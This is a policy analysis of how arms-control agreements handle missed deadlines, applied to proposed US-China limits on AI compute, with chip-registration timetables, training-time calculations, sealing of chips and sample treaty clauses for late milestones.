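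The case of Russia's RS-24 missile provides some support for this argument. The 1991 START treaty did not let Russia add warheads to an existing type of missile. In 2007 Russia tested the RS-24 with several warheads and declared it a new type, although it was essentially identical to a single-warhead missile Russia already had. The United States chose not to object, and the two governments agreed that inspectors would tell the missiles apart by a red-painted box on the front of the new one's container. Podvig and Woolf present this as a successful compromise, but they acknowledge that it let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads that it could not otherwise have deployed. Critics could fairly say that the RS-24 still violated the treaty and that the box only made it identifiable.

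The United States missed its chemical weapons deadline by eleven years and cancelled its only permitted method of plutonium disposal, so Dodge goes too far in writing that it follows treaties to the letter while its adversaries ignore them when convenient. It has been patient with other governments, but it has also benefited from their patience.

The usual reply to the critics is that retaliating too soon can destroy an agreement that is still useful. Stopping oil shipments to North Korea in 2002, for example, led it to end the freeze on its plutonium programme, the one closer to producing a bomb. Critics can answer that continuing the shipments would have taught other governments that they could cheat and still receive the promised benefits. That harm is real, though nobody can measure it well.

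The dispute over the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk suggests that a government can stay in an agreement while insisting that a violation be corrected. The United States remained in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty throughout the dispute but rejected Soviet offers to freeze construction or convert the radar to another use. It also warned that the Senate might not approve the START treaty while the radar remained. In September 1989, six years after the first complaint, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed to dismantle the radar. Podvig and Woolf credit both American firmness and the Soviet wish for further arms control. That wish was probably essential, because the Soviet Union had ignored similar complaints for years. Roberts found few cases in which anyone had brought a serious violator back into compliance without a change of regime, which is discouraging for advocates of both punishment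 and patience.

How long a government can safely wait depends mainly on what the other side could gain in the meantime. The United States could spend six years on the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar because the radar had little military value. Podvig and Woolf note that American and Russian treaties usually leave each side enough time to respond even to a significant violation. If a rival could gain a decisive advantage in three months, a six-month cure period would be reckless, even if the rival seemed honest.

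Governments can also discourage stalling by asking for something in return for more time, such as a bond. Axelrod describes research on bonds, which a party offers voluntarily and loses if it fails to perform. Suppose a late party deposits 10 units of money in return for six more months. If it is working seriously and has a 90 per cent chance of finishing, it expects to lose 1 unit on average, while a party that has already decided not to perform expects to lose all 10. Refusing to post a bond would not prove bad faith, since a poor government may not have the money, but agreeing to post one is better evidence of good faith than another promise.

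## Staged limits on AI compute and capabilities: handling a missed milestone

No government has agreed to limit the computing power it uses for AI. The United States and China have agreed only to talk about the technology and to tell each other about incidents. Researchers have drafted much stricter agreements that would limit chips and training. A missed date under one of these agreements could be more dangerous than a late fuel oil delivery or a late reactor, because a large stock of chips can train a powerful model in days.

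### What the United States and China have agreed

After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. The next exchange was due by November. The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House did not define an incident. China's foreign ministry gave a similar account, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two trade delegations had discussed AI before the visit.

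Neither government presented this as a step towards limits. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described plans for exchanges on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in control. VOA reported that he did not say whether the incident channel was working.

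Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Existing chip limits, including the American rule of November 2026, are restrictions that one country placed on the other.

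It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. Reuters and VOA reports on the summit mention neither an exchange nor a working channel. A slip into December would be weak evidence of bad faith, as the missed deadlines in the Iran talks of 2014 and 2015 were. The channel has no due date and no test of completion, so nobody can say it is late. The two governments could fix this by exchanging a test message every month and announcing that they had done so.

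### A draft treaty with six stages and few dates

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is a full draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. It is meant to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people at every mental task until someone knows how to do it safely. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations), a little less than developers used for some leading models of 2025, and require approval for runs above 10²² FLOP. A council, at first made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would do most of the checking.

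An appendix describes six stages by which the two countries might get there. It gives no dates and no tests of completion, so the last column lists some suggestions.

| Stage | Main steps | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation | Joint declaration on responsible AI; no first use of AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; early tracking of chips | Both leaders publish the same text |
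| 2. Transparency | Secure channels between officials; confidential yearly disclosures; advance notice of large training runs | Each side confirms that it has received the other's disclosure |
| 3. Commitments | Negotiation of the limits; trials of ways to verify how chips are used | Inspectors from both sides detect a prohibited run staged for the trial |
| 4. Full agreement | The limits and inspections take effect | Inspectors confirm that the declared chips are under monitoring |
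| 5. Preparation | Research on making superintelligence safe | None that both sides would be likely to accept today |
| 6. Superintelligence | Developers build it safely | None that both sides would be likely to accept today |

Scher and colleagues call this a hypothetical path, not a recommendation, so the missing dates are not a serious flaw. But any government that adopted the plan would have to add them. The United States and China have so far taken some of its steps out of order. The incident channel resembles a stage 2 step, but the two leaders have not yet published the stage 1 joint declaration.

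The treaty text itself is more exact. Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (the H100 is an Nvidia chip common in AI data centres), register it and put it in a monitored site. Another appendix sets out a faster timetable for the largest clusters, and calculates how quickly each size could reach the two training limits:

| Size of cluster, in H100s | Due to be registered | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
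|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | 2 minutes | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 7 days | 2 years |

For all but the largest clusters, the due date allows about as much time as the cluster would need to finish a prohibited run. The schedule makes sense, but it leaves no room for lateness. If a government registered a cluster of 1,000 chips on day 13 instead of day 10, the owner could already have completed a run that the treaty bans.

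The two timetables also conflict. The treaty requires every covered cluster to be in a monitored site within 120 days, but the appendix allows two years to register the smallest ones. If the appendix is realistic, every country with many small clusters would be in breach on day 121. The ten-year deadline in the Chemical Weapons Convention proved similarly unrealistic.

The draft has no cure period and no rule for extensions, but some of its powers could apply to a late party. A country that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The council can then demand more monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. If the technical body can't verify what a group of chips is doing, their owner must switch them off. As a last resort, other countries may sabotage, seize or bomb the chips of a country that they credibly believe is trying to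 build superintelligence.

The draft has no response designed for a country that is late simply because it is disorganised. It also lets the late party obstruct the investigation, because inspecting a suspected site would need the agreement of every council member. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection of its own territory. The other country would still have its own intelligence agencies, but it would have to judge the missed date without the best evidence.

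### Proposals that deal mainly with verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) focuses on how countries could check one another's use of thousands of chips or more. It proposes six separate layers of evidence: security features inside chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A full version of any one layer is supposed to be enough to verify compliance.

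Baker and colleagues do not discuss late milestones as such, but they suggest what to do when findings are ambiguous. The inspecting side could ask for clarification, investigate the suspicious site more closely, use more intrusive methods, or demand that some or all of the other side's chips be switched off in the meantime. It could also impose part of a penalty, so that nobody could build up a serious violation from many doubtful ones. These options would also suit a missed date. But Baker and colleagues note that switching chips off only gives assurance about declared chips.

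In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared a 2025 report by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative with seven other proposals. They found that the report included inspectors, cameras, a registry of chip locations and tracking of new chips, but set no limit on training. They classed it, like the report by Baker and colleagues, as a study of verification rather than a complete agreement. A country can't miss a milestone under either report until negotiators add an obligation and a date.

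Koopmanschap and Barten's own contribution is closer to a test of completion. They divide the task into three parts, each with a criterion for success:

- no monitored site breaks the rules
- every new chip above the threshold goes into a monitored site
- inspectors find every existing chip above the threshold and bring it into a monitored site

Negotiators could turn each criterion into a milestone, but the last one is nearly impossible to confirm, because an inspector who finds no hidden chips may have missed some. Koopmanschap and Barten say they do not cover how governments should respond to violations and settle disputes.

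Barten's organisation, the Existential Risk Observatory, has also proposed a conditional treaty, in which governments would halt potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. The halt would depend on a trigger instead of a fixed date, so a government that wanted to stall would dispute whether the trigger had occurred. OpenAI made that kind of argument about its own safeguards in 2026. Negotiators would have to specify in advance which tests count and who runs them.

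### Why an honest government could be late

Even a government that meant to comply would struggle to find all its chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it could attribute about 1.1 million to China but not to particular owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

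Smuggling makes chips harder to count. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The Chinese government may not know who has them, and their owners have good reason not to report them. A cluster that a Chinese company runs in Malaysia could also appear on two registers or on neither, if a treaty counts chips by territory and the company counts them by owner.

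The monitoring equipment may also be late. According to Baker and colleagues, someone still has to design or identify suitable network taps and sensors, and build secure computers to analyse the data. Scher and colleagues expect that developing chips with self-monitoring that governments could trust would take two to five years, though they hope engineers could adapt existing chips in one or two. In the United States, owners could sue over compensation if the government took their property.

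Secrecy could cause some of the hardest disputes. Under the Scher draft, a developer would have to show inspectors all the code and data for a large training run. A company would fear losing trade secrets, and a military laboratory would fear far more damaging leaks.

An honest government could usually support these explanations with evidence soon after a missed date:

| Cause of delay | Evidence it could provide | What would still be suspicious |
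|---|---|---|
| Errors in the inventory | Serial numbers, resale invoices, the broken chips themselves | Corrections that come only after inspectors find something |
| Smuggled chips | Seizures, prosecutions, access to the investigators' files | Large clusters turning up in state laboratories |
| Chips abroad | Confirmation from the country where they are | A host country that refuses to let anyone look |
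| No room in monitored sites | Chips in storage with the power off | Chips that keep running while they wait |
| Unfinished monitoring equipment | Joint test results and a funded plan | Refusal of simpler checks, such as resident inspectors |
| Secrecy | An offer to switch the chips off instead of revealing their work | Refusal of both inspection and a shutdown |

The answers in the last column do not prove defection, but a refusal to let inspectors confirm that idle chips are idle would be fairly strong evidence of it, because an honest government gives up little by agreeing.

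### Delays that reduce compute and delays that leave it running

Suppose an agreement lets each country own up to a million monitored chips. If a country planned to build ten data centres and finishes only six on time, it has less computing power than the agreement allows. The delay hurts only the late country. It should concern an observer only if the country has already bought the chips for the unfinished data centres, because those chips must be stored or in use somewhere else.

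A country that is late to declare chips, move them to monitored sites or stop a banned activity keeps a capability it promised to give up or expose. This benefits the country whether or not the delay was intentional.

Late monitoring equipment is harmless to the other side if the chips stay switched off until the sensors arrive. If the chips run without sensors, the country is in practice late in declaring what it does with them. Negotiators should therefore write each milestone so that inaction leads to less computing. For example, they should write "run no chips after June without sensors" instead of "install sensors by June."

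The exception is a country that gives up its own chips in return for access to a shared data centre. A delay in building the centre would harm that country, much as late reactors harmed North Korea, so it would need a remedy too, such as permission to keep some of its own chips running under inspection.

### An example with 180,000 missing chips

Suppose a country must have 1,000,000 H100-class chips in monitored sites by a certain date. On that date, inspectors count 820,000. The country blames bad records and says it needs another month.

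The danger depends on what the missing 180,000 chips could do in that month. The time they need for a training run is:

time = FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip achieves in practice. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and utilisation is 40 per cent, the 180,000 chips together do 7.2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 1.4 million seconds, or 16 days. Scher and colleagues assume an effective speed per chip about 2.5 times as high, which shortens every training time in proportion. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban training above a fixed limit, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

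| Limit on training | Time at 40 per cent utilisation | Time at the speed Scher and colleagues assume |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 4 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 39 hours | 15 hours |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 16 days | 6 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 161 days | 64 days |

A cure period is safe only if the other side can still stop a prohibited training run after the period ends. So the time the chips have already gone unmonitored, the cure period and the time needed to respond must add up to less time than the run takes.

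With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, suppose inspectors need two days after the deadline to be sure of the gap, and the other side needs seven days to find the chips and have them shut down. That leaves seven of the 16 days for a cure period, so the month the country asked for is much too long. At the higher speed, there is no safe cure period. With a limit of 10²⁴, the chips could finish a banned run within hours, before inspectors could confirm the gap.

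Even a seven-day delay is safe only if the chips were idle on the day of the deadline. If the country had 120 days to bring them in and nobody was monitoring them, they could have completed seven runs of 10²⁶ FLOP before the deadline. The period of possible use must therefore be counted from the last moment when inspectors knew the chips were off. If an agreement lets chips run unmonitored until the deadline, most of the risk comes before that date, and negotiating over a few extra days afterwards won't remove it.

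These times are a worst case, because they assume that all the missing chips work together. A single site with 180,000 chips would draw about 180 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to find sites above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 chips, unless someone has deliberately hidden them, and think 100,000 chips would be difficult to hide even with deliberate effort. If the chips were split among 18 separate sites of 10,000, each site would need about 289 days for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP but less than three days for a run of 10²⁴. Inspectors who search for large power loads and find none can therefore wait longer under a high limit, but hardly any longer under a low one. Better methods of training across distant sites would make the longer wait riskier.

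### What sealing the chips changes

Chips without power can't be used for training, whatever their owner intends. If the late country finds 150,000 of the missing chips in warehouses and lets inspectors seal them, only 30,000 can still run. Those would take 96 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, so the month the country asked for becomes reasonable. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, however, they would still reach it in only 23 hours.

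The sealed chips can wait as long as necessary. They are still late, but the delay no longer threatens anyone. Inspectors already seal nuclear material, and Scher and colleagues quote the IAEA as having more than 23,000 seals in place. Koopmanschap and Barten also regard a complete shutdown as reliable, because an operator can cut the power to a whole data centre from one point.

Sealing costs an honest country money. Baker and colleagues price an H100 at $2 an hour in one of their calculations, so leaving 180,000 idle would cost about $8.6 million a day, or $138 million over 16 days. That is a large loss over a clerical error, though small compared with the damage a prohibited run could do. If that damage were $100 billion (an invented figure) and sealing would prevent it, the rule for false alarms and missed defections would justify sealing whenever the chance of defection exceeded about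 0.14 per cent, as it would for almost any late party.

On the first day of a delay, the other side can ask for the chips to be sealed, then investigate the cause of the delay afterwards. The late country's answer is also useful evidence, because a month of idle chips costs an honest government only money, whereas a government that is secretly training a model would have to stop. But inspectors can seal only the chips they can find. A country that doesn't know where its chips are will look the same as one that is hiding them, so the other side has to plan for the worse case.

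### When a safety evaluation is late

Some limits would apply to what an AI system can do, and their milestones would be evaluations. For example, a developer might have to pause at certain points in training and let inspectors test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or could automate AI research.

If a developer keeps training a model while its evaluation is late, the version the inspectors have tested by the time they finish will be older and probably weaker than the one the developer now has. A late result can be worse than none, because the developer can cite it as reassurance when it no longer applies.

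If the developer saves a copy of the model, stops training and waits, the delay does little harm because the inspectors test the same system that the developer has. The pause has to cover internal use as well as release, since a developer could use an unreleased model to write code or speed up its research.

Unlike with missing chips, nobody can calculate a safe cure period here. Scher and colleagues chose to limit computing operations because no one can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. Inspectors could not reliably estimate how many more days of training would produce a dangerous ability. A cautious agreement would therefore allow no cure period for continued training, though the evaluation itself can take as long as necessary.

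An evaluation can also be late because of the inspectors. They may lack a good test, or they may want to slow down a rival. Under the Scher draft, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve every large training run in writing. Either country's inspectors could hold up the other's laboratories for months by asking for one more document. Before blaming the developer, observers should check who had the next task when the deadline passed.

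### Sample clauses for a late milestone

These clauses are for an agreement between two countries with a joint team of inspectors. The numbers are only illustrative.

1. Notice. A party that expects to miss a date shall tell the other party and the inspectors within 48 hours of learning this. It shall state how many chips the delay affects, where it last recorded them, whether they have power, and the cause.
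2. Pause. Before its registration date, a covered chip may run only at a declared site with inspectors present. After that date, its owner shall keep it switched off until the inspectors have registered it.
3. Extension on evidence. The inspectors may extend a date by up to 30 days at a time for chips that they have counted and sealed. The late party shall give them evidence of the cause and a plan with dates and costs. They shall not extend the date for chips that they have not found.
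4. Missing chips. The late party shall account for missing chips within seven days, or within a quarter of the time in which those chips could reach the training limit, whichever is shorter. The inspectors shall calculate this time and revise their assumptions every three months.
5. Automatic consequences. If chips are still missing after that, the late party shall switch off declared chips of equal power, admit inspectors within 24 hours to any site they name, and accept no new chips. The other party may withhold its next step. No vote or finding of fault is necessary. These measures end within a day of the inspectors accounting for the chips.
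6. Evaluations. If an evaluation is incomplete on its due date, the developer shall stop training the model and shall not use or release it. The inspectors shall finish within 14 days of receiving access. If they are late, the model stays paused, a joint commission shall meet within three days, and the party whose inspectors caused the delay shall pay for the idle chips.

In the example, with a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, the country would have four days to account for the 180,000 chips. It could still have its month for any chips it found and sealed.

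The fifth clause makes the other side's next step conditional on performance, so that side could withhold the step without having to prove a material breach. The clauses also set a time limit and a penalty, which the 2011 decision on chemical weapons did not.

### How the clauses hold up against fast progress

AI developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If the computing power needed to train a dangerous model fell by 90%, the 180,000 chips could train one in 39 hours instead of 16 days. A cure period fixed at four days would then be unsafe, although it was reasonable when the negotiators wrote it.

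The fourth clause deals with this through a formula that automatically shortens the time allowed when the training limit is lowered. This works only if the limit is kept up to date. The Scher draft lets the head of the technical body change a limit immediately for 30 days when waiting would be a security risk, after which the council has to approve the change. That is quick for a treaty, but either government could then veto the change, and a country that was behind schedule would have a motive to do so.

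With a very low limit, the clauses about late chips mostly fail. A quarter of four hours is one hour, and inspectors who can reach a site within 24 hours would arrive long after the run had ended. Only the second clause would still offer much protection, because it keeps chips from running unwatched. It is also the hardest to accept, since switching off a million chips for lack of inspectors would cost $48 million a day at $2 per chip-hour. Both governments would therefore need to train hundreds of inspectors before the agreement took effect.

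### How they hold up against stalling

A government that wanted to stall could locate its chips slowly, declare a few thousand each month and request an extension for every batch. This kind of behaviour attracts little attention under the mine ban treaty. Under a compute agreement, it would gain the government almost nothing and hurt it more than anyone else, because each batch would stay sealed while newer chips made it obsolete.

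A more determined cheat might accept the automatic penalties, switching off 180,000 monitored chips to keep 180,000 hidden ones, if the hidden chips could train a model that gave it a decisive advantage. The penalties are strong enough to discourage carelessness and ordinary profiteering, but they would mostly provide early warning of a dash for superintelligence. The other side would need stronger measures ready before the cure period ended.

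The clauses would also punish honest governments. A country that had lost track of 20,000 smuggled chips would have to switch off 20,000 legal ones at a cost of almost $1 million a day, perhaps for years. Negotiators could make this less unfair by letting the inspectors write off missing chips after a thorough joint search. But a cheating government would try to have its hidden chips written off too. The allowance would have to stay small, because under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, even 1,000 chips working together could finish a banned run in 29 days.

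The largest gap in this example is that it assumes an accurate starting count of 1,000,000 chips. Inspectors noticed that 180,000 were missing only because they knew how many to expect. If the country had declared 820,000 at the start and nobody could show otherwise, it would have met its milestone on time, and none of these clauses would have applied. Before arguing about cure periods, the two governments would need to agree on a starting count, using sales records, factory output and their own intelligence. With perhaps a million chips unaccounted for worldwide, that count would be uncertain by more than the 180,000-chip shortfall.
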